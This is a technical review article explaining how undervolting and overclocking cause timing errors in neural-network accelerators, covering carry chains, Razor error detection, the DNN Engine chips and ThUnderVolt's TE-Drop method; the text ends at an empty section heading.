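# Timing errors in deep learning accelerators under reduced voltage and overclocking

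## How lower voltage or a faster clock produces wrong results

A deep learning accelerator is a chip, or a block within a larger chip, that does the arithmetic of neural networks. The maker guarantees that it computes correctly at its nominal voltage and up to a stated clock frequency. Undervolting saves energy by running the chip below nominal voltage, usually without slowing the clock. Overclocking saves time by running the chip faster than the guarantee allows for its voltage. If either is taken too far, some signals inside the chip arrive late, and the circuit stores a wrong number, called a timing error, and continues computing with it. The chip is not damaged, and it computes correctly again once the voltage and clock return to their rated values.

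Engineers first allowed timing errors deliberately in ordinary processors, to save energy. More recent experiments induce them in neural network hardware, to attack a model or to harden it. The harm an error does depends largely on which bits are wrong, and that depends on how the circuits add.

### What the circuits compute

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and produces another list. To compute each new number, the layer multiplies every activation by a weight (a number learned in training), adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces any negative total with zero. For many inputs at once, the multiplying and adding amount to a matrix product plus the bias, Y = WA + b. This is the most computationally intensive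 operation in running a network, as Zhang, Ghodsi and colleagues (2018) explain in *ThUnderVolt*.

Suppose a layer has activations 3, 3 and 5, and one of its outputs has weights 1, −2 and 1 and no bias. The products are 3, −6 and 5, which add up to 2. A multiply-accumulate (MAC) unit computes this in three steps, each time multiplying one weight by one activation and adding the product to a running total called the partial sum. The partial sum goes from 3 to −3 to 2. The last addition, −3 + 5, is more demanding for the hardware than its small numbers suggest.

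Accelerators contain hundreds or thousands of MAC units, often in a systolic array, a grid in which each unit passes data to its neighbours in step with a shared clock. *FATE* (Zhang and Garg, 2018) describes a version in which each unit holds one weight. Activations enter from the left and move one unit to the right per clock cycle. Partial sums move down the columns at the same pace, gain one product at every unit and leave at the bottom as finished totals. An N × N grid needs 2N + B cycles for a batch of B inputs. Google's Tensor Processing Unit has a 256 × 256 grid, so it can process 256 inputs in 768 cycles, performing nearly 17 million multiplications. In other designs, the partial sum stays in a register called the accumulator, and the weights and activations move past it.

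Flip-flops, which each store one bit, sit between one stage of logic and the next. At each clock edge, they copy the values at their inputs and hold them until the next edge. Between edges, the new values pass through the gates of the multiplier and the adder. If a signal has not settled by the next edge, the flip-flop stores whatever value is at its input, usually an ordinary 0 or 1 that looks no different from a correct one. The slowest chain of gates between two flip-flops, called the critical path, therefore limits the clock speed.

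### Voltage, power and delay

The reason to lower the voltage is the formula for dynamic power, the power a circuit uses in switching:

P = a · C · V² · f

Here a is the activity (how much of the circuit switches in a typical cycle), C the capacitance that the switching has to charge, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. Leakage, the current that flows even when nothing switches, adds a term that also shrinks with voltage. Dividing the switching power by f gives the switching energy per cycle, a · C · V². Slowing the clock alone therefore makes the work take longer without reducing this energy, while lowering the voltage reduces the energy of every operation in proportion to V².

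The price is delay. A gate switches by moving an amount of charge proportional to V, and the current that moves it grows with the margin between V and the threshold voltage Vth, at which a transistor begins to conduct. Sakurai and Newton (1990), in *Alpha-Power Law MOSFET Model and its Applications to CMOS Inverter Delay*, showed that this current is close to proportional to (V − Vth)^α. Older theory had α = 2. They measured 1.2 and 1.5 for the two types of transistor in a process with gates about a micrometre long, and found that α falls towards 1 as transistors shrink. Charge over current gives the delay t, and Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, put it next to the condition that every path in the chip has to meet:

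t ∝ V / (V − Vth)^α, with t ≤ 1/f

For example, if Vth is 0.3 V and α is 1.3, lowering the supply from 0.9 V to 0.72 V cuts switching energy by 36%, to (0.72/0.9)² = 0.64 of its original value. The delay expression rises from 0.9/0.6^1.3, about 1.75, to 0.72/0.42^1.3, about 2.22, so every gate takes about 27% longer. A path that used 75% of the clock period now uses 95% and still meets timing, but one that used 90% now needs 114% and fails.

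The curve gets much steeper at lower voltages. Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, simulated a 32 × 32 systolic array in a 2 nm process. Its top clock frequency was 2.8 GHz at 0.9 V, 2.1 GHz at 0.7 V, 1.3 GHz at 0.5 V and 0.6 GHz at 0.4 V. The constants from the illustration, scaled to match at 0.9 V, give 2.1, 1.2 and 0.6 GHz at the three lower voltages. This close fit is partly luck, because the constants were invented and Sakurai and Newton warn against using their model near the threshold voltage.

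Differences between transistors also matter more at low voltage, because the formula depends on the gap between V and Vth. With the same constants, a transistor whose threshold is 0.03 V too high slows its gate by 7% at 0.9 V but by 59% at 0.4 V. When Maras and colleagues allowed for such variation, the safe clock dropped from 1.3 to 1.0 GHz at 0.5 V, and from 0.6 to 0.4 GHz at 0.4 V.

Overclocking violates the same condition by shortening the clock period instead of slowing the gates. If the illustrative chip stays at 0.9 V and its clock runs 27% faster, the two paths again need 95% and 114% of the period, so the same path fails at the same step of the calculation. However, the overclocked chip uses as much switching energy per operation as it did at its rated speed, while the undervolted one uses 36% less.

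In *VeSGA*, Tahmasivand, Poursiami and colleagues (2026) combined lower voltage with a faster clock on a single board carrying an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can configure. Their circuit classifies graphs by majority votes over long strings of bits. It is not a neural network, but the same timing rules apply. They first lowered the core supply from 0.85 V to 0.65 V, the minimum the board's regulator could deliver. At the design clock of 187.5 MHz, all 7,538 results stayed exact to the last bit, and the dynamic energy per graph halved. They then raised the clock while keeping the supply at 0.65 V. The first wrong bits appeared at 214 MHz in one of six processing elements, within the block that the design software's timing report had listed as critical. At 250 MHz, the logic that moves data in and out locked up, and only reprogramming the chip restored it.

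Late signals in control logic can hang a chip, while late signals in arithmetic only produce wrong numbers. How soon control logic fails as the voltage drops or the clock speeds up depends on the design. In the array that Zhang and Garg simulated, the control logic was so simple and fast that every timing error occurred in a MAC unit.

### How a late carry becomes a large error

A common arrangement, and the one in several of the simulated arrays, is 8-bit weights and activations with a 24-bit partial sum. Negative numbers are in two's complement, a notation in which the top bit of a 24-bit number counts as −8,388,608 and all other bits count as positive. The step from the example above then looks like this:

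| Value | 24-bit two's complement |
|---|---|
| −3 | 1111 1111 1111 1111 1111 1101 |
| 5 | 0000 0000 0000 0000 0000 0101 |
| Correct sum, 2 | 0000 0000 0000 0000 0000 0010 |
| Top bit late, −8,388,606 | 1000 0000 0000 0000 0000 0010 |

In the third column from the right, −3 and 5 both have a 1, so the sum is 0 and a 1 carries to the left. In each of the 21 columns further left, −3 has a 1 and 5 has a 0, so the sum is 1 until the carry arrives, then changes to 0 as the carry moves on. The answer is correct only after the carry has reached the last column. If the clock edge comes when only the top bit has yet to change, the stored result is −8,388,608 + 2 = −8,388,606 instead of 2.

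A carry that almost finishes causes the largest error. In the simplest kind of adder, a carry that stopped eight places short would leave −65,534, and the error would be 128 times smaller than if the carry had missed only the top bit. Faster adders take shortcuts with the carry, so the clock edge can capture other mixtures of old and new bits. The largest product of two signed 8-bit numbers is 16,384. An error in the top bit is as large as 512 such products, so no later term in the sum is likely to cancel it.

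The effect on the next layer depends on whether the error makes the total negative or positive. ReLU would turn −8,388,606 into 0, which is close to the correct 2. If the total should have been −3 but the top bit stayed at 0, the stored value would be 8,388,605, and ReLU would pass that to the next layer instead of 0.

Simulations of real circuits also show that high-order bits are more prone to timing errors. Maras and colleagues found that the critical path of their array was in the accumulator's adder. When they left out transistor variation, almost all the errors fell within the top seven of the 24 bits. A timing analysis of a 22 nm array in *CREATE* (2026) also found frequent large errors in the higher bits, which have longer carry chains.

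Sign changes in the partial sum are the main trigger of timing errors. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *READ*, compared MAC units across different layers and found that the timing error rate rose and fell with the rate of these sign changes. They then tested the link by changing only the order of the additions. After a ReLU no activation is negative, so the sign of each product is the sign of its weight. If the MAC unit takes the non-negative weights first, the partial sum rises, then falls, and crosses zero at most once. For example, adding products of 3, 5 and −6 in that order gives partial sums of 3, 8 and 2, which never change sign. An array computes many outputs at once and no single order suits all of them, so the method can only approximate this ordering. Even so, the timing error rate per MAC operation fell 7.8-fold on average across two families of image networks, and up to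 37.9-fold in some layers. This is better evidence than the correlation because the hardware, the voltage and the final sums were all unchanged.

Zhang and Garg addressed the same weakness by using sign-magnitude form, which keeps a number's sign in a separate bit. A small total that crosses zero then does not have to flip all its high-order bits. At equal classification accuracy, their simulated sign-magnitude array saved 18% more energy than the two's-complement one.

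Timing errors are unlike random bit flips because whether a bit goes wrong depends on both the current and previous values, which together determine which bits have to change. Fornt, Fontova-Musté and colleagues (2025) observed this dependence in simulations for *GAVINA*. Many studies still model timing errors as random flips for convenience, as exact timing simulation can be impractically slow. Zhang and Garg estimated that simulating one image network on 256 pictures this way would take 384 hours, too long for them to run in full.

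A small error rate per operation can also produce a much larger error rate per output. If each MAC operation fails independently with probability p, an output that takes N operations is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With one failure per 10,000 operations, nearly 10% of outputs that take 1,000 operations are wrong. Interpreting a timing error rate therefore requires knowing whether it is measured per MAC operation, per finished output or for the whole array.

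### Guardbands, and how designers spend them

Chipmakers prevent timing errors with a guardband, a safety margin in voltage or frequency. According to *Razor* (Ernst, Kim and colleagues, 2003), this margin has to cover dips in the supply voltage, changes in temperature, small differences in the size and chemistry of transistors, and interference between neighbouring wires. It also has to cover ageing, which slows transistors over the years. Because the margin must be large enough for the worst chip under the worst combination of conditions, which may be very rare, most chips run at a higher voltage than they need most of the time.

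Dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS) saves energy while keeping the guarantee of correct timing. When the workload is light, software or firmware lowers the clock frequency and the voltage together. According to *Razor*, playing a video takes about ten times the computing performance of playing music, so a phone playing music can run slower and at lower voltage. Each pairing of voltage and frequency still includes its guardband. Undervolting and overclocking use the same controls, but they lower the voltage or raise the frequency without adjusting the other to match. Changing the voltage can take many clock cycles. In *VolTune*, Ben Ahmed, Hirofuchi and Fukai (2026) built a voltage controller into an FPGA's logic and measured 2.3 milliseconds for a voltage change, which is 460,000 cycles of a 200 MHz clock.

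Ernst and colleagues wanted to eliminate the guardband. Their Razor flip-flop samples each signal at the clock edge and again a little later, in a second storage element called a shadow latch. If the samples differ, the signal was late. The circuit then copies the later, correct value into the main flip-flop, which takes one clock cycle. A controller can adjust the voltage according to how often this happens. In their prototype, the second sample came half a period after the first, late enough to catch the example path that needs 114% of its period. The voltage must never fall so far that the second sample is also wrong. Very fast paths need extra delay, or the next value could overwrite the shadow latch before the comparison.

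Only 192 of the 2,408 flip-flops in the prototype 64-bit processor needed Razor, which in simulation cut power by more than 40% on average compared with conventional voltage scaling. Bull, Dasika and colleagues later fabricated a 65 nm chip with Razor, described in *A Power efficient 32bit ARM Processor using Timing error Detection*.

Razor is worthwhile because most operations finish early and only certain inputs exercise the critical path. Maras and colleagues doubt that this holds for systolic arrays. They argue that the structure is so regular that worst-case delays are normal, and that a carry chain slowed by variation will fail persistently. The results on sign changes suggest that how often the long carry path is used depends on the workload: constantly in a layer whose partial sums keep crossing zero, and seldom in a well-ordered one.

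Razor is the classic example of error detection and recovery, in which the hardware finds each timing error and repairs or repeats the operation. The alternative, error propagation, lets wrong values pass into later computation and relies on the network to tolerate them. Propagation adds no delay and needs no special flip-flops, but it is risky unless something keeps errors out of the high-order bits, where a late carry can cause a large error. Recovery keeps the results exact, but when one unit of a systolic array waits, all the others must wait too, and with tens of thousands of units these delays soon cancel the benefit of the lower voltage or faster clock.

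Both approaches must also handle metastability. A signal that changes at the clock edge can leave a flip-flop's output between 0 and 1, and downstream gates may then read it as different values. Ernst and colleagues added a metastability detector. Fornt and colleagues, whose design lets errors propagate, calculated that without protection a single flip-flop in a 12 nm process at 100 MHz would fail this way about once a microsecond. They put synchronising flip-flops between the undervolted logic and the rest of the chip.

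### Wrong bits in weight memory

Low voltage also corrupts memory, by a different mechanism. On-chip memory is mostly SRAM, which stores each bit in a cell made of two inverters (gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0), each maintaining the other's output. Transistors vary slightly, so every cell slightly favours either 0 or 1. At low voltage, reading a cell can flip it to the value it favours, and later reads then return the same wrong bit. Kim, Howe and colleagues (2017) stress in *MATIC* that allowing more time does not fix this failure, although it does fix reads that fail because the memory responds too slowly. A timing error in a MAC unit, by contrast, depends on the data being processed, and a slower clock removes it.

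The faulty memory cells stay the same, so a network can be retrained to tolerate them. Kim and colleagues built a small 65 nm accelerator whose SRAM, rated at 0.9 V, began to produce wrong bits when the voltage fell to 0.53 V. They mapped the faulty cells and retrained the network with those faults in place. On handwritten digits, the error rate was 9.4% at 0.9 V. At 0.50 V, it rose to 70.7% with the original network but only to 13.0% with the retrained one. Their main result, a 3.3-fold cut in energy, came from running logic and memory at 0.55 V, with the clock slowed from 250 MHz at the nominal voltage to 17.8 MHz.

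A fault map applies only to one chip at one voltage. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, found that networks trained on one pattern of faults did badly on others. They instead flipped weight bits at random during training, so that the network would not depend on any particular memory cell. They also kept the weights small and chose a number format more robust to bit errors. On a standard set of small images, this allowed energy savings of about 20% and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. High-order bits matter here too, because flipping the top bit of a weight shifts it by half of the whole range.

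Studies of timing errors usually ignore memory faults because they assume that error-correcting codes, which store extra check bits with each word, will repair them. This assumption is reasonable at moderate voltages but less so at lower ones, because the number of bad cells grows exponentially as the voltage falls and common codes can correct only one wrong bit per word. Stutz and colleagues calculate that when 1% of cells are bad, 13.5% of 64-bit words contain at least two bad cells.

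## The DNN Engine, a 28 nm chip that tolerates timing errors

Error propagation adds little overhead because no circuit has to repair or repeat anything, but a single late carry can make a sum badly wrong. The DNN Engine was an early test, in a real chip, of whether a few simple circuits could limit that damage. Researchers at Harvard University and the chip designer Arm built it for small, energy-constrained devices that classify their own sensor readings. *A 28nm SoC with a 1.2GHz 568nJ/Prediction Sparse Deep-Neural-Network Engine* (Whatmough, Lee and colleagues, 2017) presented the first measurements, and *DNN Engine* (Whatmough, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gave the full design. The chip detects late signals with Razor flip-flops but never stops to repeat an operation.

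### Eight lanes and a megabyte of weights

The engine runs fully connected networks, in which every output of a layer depends on every activation from the layer before. It has eight MAC units, called lanes, which compute eight outputs of a layer at once. In each clock cycle, the chip reads one activation, sends it to all eight lanes, and reads eight weights, one per lane. Each lane multiplies the activation by its weight and adds the product to its own 32-bit accumulator. After the last activation, the chip adds the bias, applies ReLU and starts on the next eight outputs. The chip uses each activation it reads in eight multiplications but each weight in only one, so traffic from the weight memory limits how many lanes are useful.

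Fetching weights from a separate memory chip would use orders of magnitude more energy, so the designers put 1 MB of SRAM beside the engine. Their main test network classifies MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network has 784 inputs (one per pixel), three layers with 256 outputs each and a final layer with 10. Its 334,336 weights fit in the SRAM even at 16 bits each.

ReLU turns many activations into zeros, and many of the others are too small to matter, so the chip skips them. It compares each new activation with a threshold, which the designers set for each layer by checking the effect on accuracy. It drops anything smaller and keeps a list of the rest, so the next layer reads only the weights it needs. On MNIST, this cuts memory reads, multiplications and clock cycles about fourfold. Skipping accounts for a large part of the chip's energy savings, though it is unrelated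 to timing errors.

### Detecting late signals

Signals can safely arrive late only where weights come out of memory and in the MAC units. Every bit in both places has a Razor flip-flop. All other paths have a 30% timing margin, so the control logic keeps working when the arithmetic starts to run late.

In this version of Razor, the second sample comes from a latch that stays open after the clock edge for an adjustable 90 to 300 picoseconds. If the latch's sample differs from the flip-flop's, the circuit flags that bit. Counters on the chip record how many words contain at least one flagged bit. A switch selects which sample goes on to the rest of the circuit, so the researchers could test the same chip with and without the late values.

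The protected cells are 3.24 times as large as ordinary ones, but fewer than 11% of the chip's flip-flops need them.

### Sign-magnitude numbers

Trained weights cluster around zero, and their signs are close to random. In 8-bit two's complement, +1 is 0000 0001 and −1 is 1111 1111, so a weight of −1 following a weight of +1 changes seven bits. In sign-magnitude form, −1 is 1000 0001, so only the sign bit changes. A late signal causes no error in a bit that has the same value in both weights, because the old value is already correct. Sign-magnitude form therefore protects most high-order bits from timing errors.

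Adding numbers of mixed sign is awkward in this form, so each lane has two accumulators, one for positive products and one for the sizes of the negative ones. The chip subtracts the negative total from the positive one at the end. For the earlier example with products of 3, −6 and 5, the running positive totals are 3, 3 and 8, and the running negative totals are 0, 6 and 6. The answer is 8 − 6 = 2. Neither total crosses zero, so the 21-column carry does not occur during accumulation, a result that the reordering method in *READ* could only approximate.

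The test chip contains both two's complement and sign-magnitude arithmetic, which allowed a direct comparison. At any given voltage, the share of flagged words was only marginally higher for two's complement. However, the network stayed accurate at a higher rate of flagged words with sign-magnitude arithmetic. This is likely because a word counts once whichever of its bits is late, and in sign-magnitude form the late bits are mostly low-order ones.

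MNIST may understate the benefit of sign-magnitude form. Zhang and Garg compared it with two's complement in simulation, though they handled flagged errors differently from the DNN Engine. On a digit network with the same layer sizes, two's complement already did well, and sign-magnitude form added little. On AlexNet, a much larger image network, sign-magnitude form raised accuracy by up to 14.45% at equal energy savings.

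### Time borrowing and bit masking

A wrong weight corrupts one product, but a wrong bit in an accumulator stays in the sum until the output is finished. The arithmetic therefore needs stronger protection than the memory. Most of that protection comes from time borrowing, which lets a late signal use part of the next clock cycle.

This works because only the path into the accumulator is slow. A weight and an activation have to pass through the multiplier and then the adder within one cycle, while the value already in the accumulator only has to pass through the adder. Suppose the clock runs at 1 GHz, a period of 1,000 picoseconds. A sum that needs 114% of that period arrives 140 picoseconds after the clock edge. If the latch stays open for 300 picoseconds, it captures the correct sum and passes it on. The next product is still in the multiplier, so the adder loses no time. Razor still flags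 the sum as late, although its value is correct.

If a sum arrives after the latch has closed, Razor may miss the error, because the flip-flop and the latch hold the same old value. A longer pulse lets Razor detect later arrivals, but designers must then add more delay to the fastest paths.

Time borrowing suits the weight memory less well, because a late weight goes straight into the multiplier, at the start of the slow path. The chip instead uses bit masking, which sets any flagged bit of a weight to zero. The result may still be wrong, but in sign-magnitude form, clearing any bit other than the sign moves the weight towards zero. For instance, the weight −3 is 1000 0011, and clearing one of its two low bits gives −1 or −2. In two's complement, −3 is 1111 1101, and clearing the second bit from the left gives −67. Only a late signal triggers masking. If low voltage has flipped a memory cell,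 the wrong bit arrives on time, so Razor does not detect it.

### What a violation rate of one in ten means

To measure tolerance, Whatmough and colleagues fixed the clock at 1 GHz, lowered the voltage and ran all 10,000 MNIST test images with 16-bit weights. They recorded how high the timing violation rate could go while accuracy stayed at 98.36% or better. This accuracy threshold is 0.14 percentage points below the accuracy without timing errors, which is equivalent to 14 more misclassified images.

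With sign-magnitude weights and bit masking, the memory tolerated timing violation rates above 10⁻¹, or more than one word in ten. The arithmetic tolerated similar rates, mainly because of time borrowing, since sign-magnitude form alone helped it only somewhat. With all the techniques enabled and timing violations in both stages, the combined rate tolerated was also above 10⁻¹. In their conference slides, Whatmough and colleagues report a more than million-fold improvement over plain two's complement. The unprotected version could therefore tolerate only about one late word in ten million.

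These rates count late signals, whether or not the result is wrong. Most flagged sums are correct because the latch accepted them late, and most flagged weights are only slightly too small. If every flag meant an error, a rate of one in ten would make nearly every number in the network wrong, because an output that takes just 64 additions has a 99.9% chance of including at least one flagged word, assuming violations are independent. The headline rate therefore measures how much lateness the circuits can tolerate. The figure of one in ten million better indicates how many raw timing errors the network itself can withstand, because without time borrowing or masking a flagged bit is wrong. It amounts to roughly one bad word for every 30 images, if the chip skips nothing, which is far less tolerance than the common description of neural networks as robust to noise would suggest.

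MNIST is also an easy test. A simple linear classifier reaches 88% accuracy, according to *DNN ENGINE*, a set of slides by Whatmough, Lee and colleagues on a later version of the chip. Networks trained to use one-bit weights can classify the digits, so a 16-bit weight has many more bits than the task needs. Whatmough, Lee and colleagues acknowledge in *Sub-uJ Deep Neural Networks for Embedded Applications* that machine learning researchers often consider such tasks "simple, if not trivial", although the tasks are demanding for a tiny device. At the chip's lowest-energy setting, the group also ran a network that recognises 12 spoken keywords, but it measured tolerance of timing violations only on the digits. Du, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *A Time-Domain Binary CNN Engine With Error-Detection-Based Resilience in 28nm CMOS*, later applied error detection to a convolutional network with binary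 weights and activations.

### Energy and speed

The DNN Engine has a nominal voltage of 0.9 V and a rated clock of 667 MHz. The rating has to hold for a chip with slow transistors at 125 °C when its supply dips to 0.81 V. The measured chip had typical transistors and ran at room temperature, so it had a large guardband that could be reduced.

At 667 MHz, the first violations appeared at 0.77 V, and accuracy held down to 0.715 V. At 0.9 V, the clock could rise beyond 1 GHz before the first violations, and accuracy held up to 1.2 GHz. The researchers call the last setting before accuracy falls the zero-margin point. They reported energy per inference, meaning the classification of one image, at three settings:

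| Clock | Supply | Margin | Energy per inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 667 MHz | 0.715 V | none | 0.36 µJ |
| 1 GHz | 0.9 V | 10% | 0.58 µJ |
| 1.2 GHz | 0.9 V | none | 0.57 µJ |

Removing the margin at 0.9 V makes the chip 20% faster but saves almost no energy, because switching energy, a · C · V², does not depend on clock frequency. The small saving is consistent with reduced leakage, since a faster chip leaks for less time per image. The formula also accounts for the lower energy at 0.715 V, since 0.57 µJ × (0.715/0.9)² ≈ 0.36 µJ.

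The best setting depends on how much speed matters. The energy-delay product, energy multiplied by time taken, penalises energy savings that come from running slowly. Assuming the same number of cycles per image, this product is about 12% lower at 1.2 GHz than at 667 MHz and 0.715 V, and 18% lower than at the margined 1 GHz setting. The lower voltage is still the better choice for a sensor that can run slowly.

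Most of the chip's total saving has little to do with timing errors. Whatmough and colleagues report that all the optimisations together cut the energy per inference from 3.28 µJ to 0.36 µJ, about ninefold. The published figures allow a rough division:

| Change | Energy falls by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Skipping small activations | 3.7 |
| 8-bit weights and sign-magnitude form | about 1.5 |
| Lowering the supply from 0.9 V to 0.77 V, before any violations | about 1.4 |
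| Lowering it from 0.77 V to 0.715 V, with violations | about 1.2 |

Undervolting reduces energy by 40% in all. A chip that could only detect timing violations, and stopped lowering its voltage at the first one, would save 30%. Tolerating violations reduces the remaining energy by about 14%. For a product, Whatmough and colleagues propose that a controller hold the chip at a small violation rate and keep the rest of the range, down to 0.715 V, as a reserve against sudden dips in the supply.

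### A 16 nm successor that tracks its own errors

The group followed this plan in a second, 16 nm chip, which again has eight lanes and 1 MB of weight memory. It runs at 0.4 V to 1 V and 57 MHz to 1.36 GHz. Lee, Whatmough and colleagues describe in *A Wide Dynamic Range Sparse FC-DNN Processor with Multi-Cycle Banked SRAM Read* how Razor circuits on the critical paths guide the supply voltage by tracking a very small, non-zero rate of timing violations.

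The target is above zero because a count of zero doesn't show how much margin is left, whereas a few violations show that the chip is close to its limit. If the count rises above the target, the chip needs more voltage or a slower clock. If it falls below, there is guardband left to remove. The chip detects violations in the same circuits that do the computation, so the setting adjusts to chip-to-chip differences, temperature and ageing without separate calibration.

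The test chip still needed some manual adjustment. Lee, Whatmough and colleagues (2019) report in *A 16-nm Always-On DNN Processor* that the Razor counters located the best settings, but the clock oscillator had no feedback loop. So the researchers reached each frequency in small steps while measuring the clock with an oscilloscope. They expected that a control loop could be added without major changes.

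Voltage control is also too slow to respond to droops, which are nanosecond-long dips in the supply voltage that occur when activity on the chip changes suddenly. A droop can cause a burst of timing violations too large for the network to tolerate, and it can corrupt the control logic. The second chip responds by combining the error signals from all its Razor latches into one signal, which lowers the clock frequency by 10% within three cycles and keeps it there for a set number of cycles. Until the slower clock takes effect, the latches tolerate late signals through time borrowing.

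A timing violation can occur at any moment, so the error signal may be metastable, meaning stuck between 0 and 1. The usual remedy, a chain of synchronising flip-flops, would add two cycles of delay. Lee and colleagues instead let the signal change only the electrical load inside the oscillator, so a metastable signal may alter the clock's speed slightly but cannot create a false clock edge.

To test the adaptive clock, a noise generator on the chip briefly short-circuits the supply through pairs of inverters. With repeated 10% droops at a supply of 0.8 V, the adaptive clock cut timing violations by 35% with synchronisers, by 56% without them, and by 80% when each slowdown lasted 12 cycles. The recovered guardband allowed 11.7% more throughput or 8.4% less energy. Accuracy on MNIST collapsed once droops exceeded 4% without the adaptive clock, but the clock and time borrowing together maintained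 it for droops of up to about 10%.

The memory has its own supply, because SRAM cannot run at voltages as low as logic can. The chip spreads the weights over four banks, so that consecutive reads usually go to different banks and each read can take two cycles. This prevents late reads and adds less than 1% to the cycle count on MNIST. With the logic at 1 V and 1.36 GHz, the memory could then run at 0.68 V, which cut total power from 135 to 93 milliwatts.

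At its most efficient setting, the 16 nm chip used 0.151 µJ per inference at 98.51% accuracy, less than half the energy of its predecessor. This saving cannot be attributed to error handling alone, because the chip also used a newer process and a much lower voltage, about 0.44 V for the logic. Lee and colleagues ran the chip at the point where the first timing violations appear, so its efficiency did not depend on the network tolerating frequent errors.

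## ThUnderVolt and dropped operations in a simulated TPU

The DNN Engine has eight MAC units, while the array in Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) has 65,536. In *ThUnderVolt*, Zhang and colleagues studied in simulation whether an array of that size could run at voltages low enough to cause timing errors. They designed a 256 × 256 array, mapped it onto the logic gates of a 45 nm process and simulated when each signal would arrive at a range of reduced voltages. They found that neither repairing timing errors nor ignoring them works well at this scale. Their alternative, TE-Drop, drops one product for every sum that arrives late.

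### Why recovery fails in a large array

Suppose each MAC unit makes one timing error in 100,000 operations. With eight units, about 0.008% of clock cycles would contain an error, and repeating them would cost almost nothing. With 65,536 units that fail independently, the chance of at least one error in a given cycle is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^65,536 ≈ 0.48

Nearly half of all cycles would then need repair. As the voltage falls, the error rate per unit rises gradually, but the share of cycles with an error somewhere in the array soon approaches 100%. At 85% of nominal voltage, Zhang and colleagues found errors in 0.01% of MAC operations. By the same formula, 99.9% of cycles would contain at least one error.

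A single error delays the whole array. The simplest form of recovery stops every flip-flop on the chip within one cycle of an error, which is impractical in a large design. A more local form passes a stall signal from unit to unit, up and to the left. When the signal reaches the left edge, all 256 rows of activations must skip a cycle so that they still meet the right partial sums. The local form therefore loses at least as much time as stopping the whole chip.

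At 85% of nominal voltage, each operation uses 0.85² = 72% of its nominal switching energy. If almost every cycle has to run twice, using that full 72% each time, the work uses about 144% of nominal energy and takes about twice as long. A designer who could accept half the speed would do better to halve the clock and lower the voltage to match, which would avoid errors entirely. In the simulation, even ideal one-cycle recovery was no longer worthwhile below 90% of nominal voltage, roughly where the first errors appeared. It saved at most 20% of the energy, close to the 19% expected from the V² rule.

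### Why propagation fails too

Letting errors propagate avoids the delays, but accuracy fell sharply in all four networks tested once the voltage dropped below 90% of nominal. Zhang and colleagues examined the third layer of a network that classifies MNIST digits. At 85% of nominal voltage, with only 0.01% of operations in error, the root-mean-square error of the layer's outputs was 33.9 times the average correct activation.

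Each output of that layer is a sum of 256 products, so about 2.5% of outputs contain an error. If the other 97.5% are correct, a typical wrong output must be off by about 200 times the average activation to produce such a large root-mean-square error. This fits the earlier explanation that late carries tend to corrupt the high-order bits.

A group at Utah State University found a similar collapse in its own simulations of a TPU, described in *Challenges and Opportunities in Near-Threshold DNN Accelerators around Timing Errors* (2020). Accuracy on MNIST stayed within 5% of its normal value up to an error rate of 0.02%. It fell to 84% at an error rate of about 0.045% and to 35% at about 0.054%. The group modelled timing errors as random flips of the output bits, so the collapse may occur at a different error rate when real signals arrive late.

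### How TE-Drop works

TE-Drop detects late sums with Razor flip-flops, but it never stops the array. If a unit's sum is late, the unit gets half of the next cycle to finish it. The unit below then passes on the corrected sum without adding its own product.

For example, suppose four units in a column have the products 3, −6, 5 and 1. The partial sums should be 3, −3, 2 and 3. The third addition, −3 + 5, needs the long carry described earlier, and its top bit arrives late:

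| Time | Third unit | Fourth unit |
|---|---|---|
| End of cycle 3 | Stores −8,388,606 instead of 2 | Receives the wrong sum |
| First half of cycle 4 | The carry finishes, giving 2 | Starts adding 1 to the wrong sum |
| Middle of cycle 4 | The shadow latch stores 2, and the mismatch raises an error signal | Is still adding |
| Second half of cycle 4 | Sends 2 and the error signal down | A switch selects 2 in place of the unit's own sum |
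| End of cycle 4 | Stores the sum for the next input | Stores 2 |

The column delivers its result on time, but the result is 2 instead of 3. In the simulated design, producing the error signal took 16.7% of a clock period and the switch took 2%, so both fit easily into the second half of the cycle.

TE-Drop loses the product from the fourth unit, which was not late. The researchers' own web page, the EnSuRe group's *Efficient Hardware for Deep Learning*, loosely describes the method as dropping the faulty operations. Dropping the late sum would lose every product from higher up the column, all of which TE-Drop preserves. The missing product is at most 1/512 the size of an error in the top bit of the sum, and usually far smaller, because most weights are close to zero.

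For output i and input j of a batch, the array computes

y(i, j) = Σ w(i, k) · a(k, j) · e(i, j, k − 1), summed over k = 1 to N

where w is a weight, a is an activation, and e is 0 if the operation just above in the column was late and 1 otherwise. For the top unit, which has nothing above it, e is 1. In the example, the third operation is late, so the fourth term disappears.

The bottom row has no unit below it to pass on a corrected sum. Pandey (2021), in *Embracing Low-Power Systems with Improvement in Security and Energy-Efficiency*, objects that TE-Drop therefore cannot handle errors in that row without delaying the array, and that these errors matter most because the sums are nearly complete. If 10% of the row's operations were late and uncaught, one finished sum in ten would be wrong. A real design would need some way to collect late sums below the last row.

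### The comparison with dropout

Zhang and colleagues compare TE-Drop with dropout and DropConnect, two training methods that randomly switch off neurons or connections so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. The comparison makes it plausible that a network could lose some products and still give the right answer. At an error rate of 10%, an output with 256 products loses about 25 of them.

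However, dropout normally applies only during training, and the finished network runs with all its connections. TE-Drop removes products when the network is in use, and the networks in this study had no special training for it. The dropped products are also not truly random, because they depend on the data and on which units are slow. If a manufacturing variation makes one unit slow, TE-Drop may keep removing the product of the unit below it. The evidence that the method works is therefore the accuracy in simulation, and the resemblance to dropout adds little.

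Later designs restored the lost product or changed which product is lost. *Approximate Computing Survey, Part II* (2023) describes a version in which an extra adder in the next MAC unit adds the missing product back. Choi and colleagues placed the Razor flip-flop between the multiplier and the adder. If a product is late, their design omits it and passes the previous partial sum down unchanged.

### Dividing an error budget among layers

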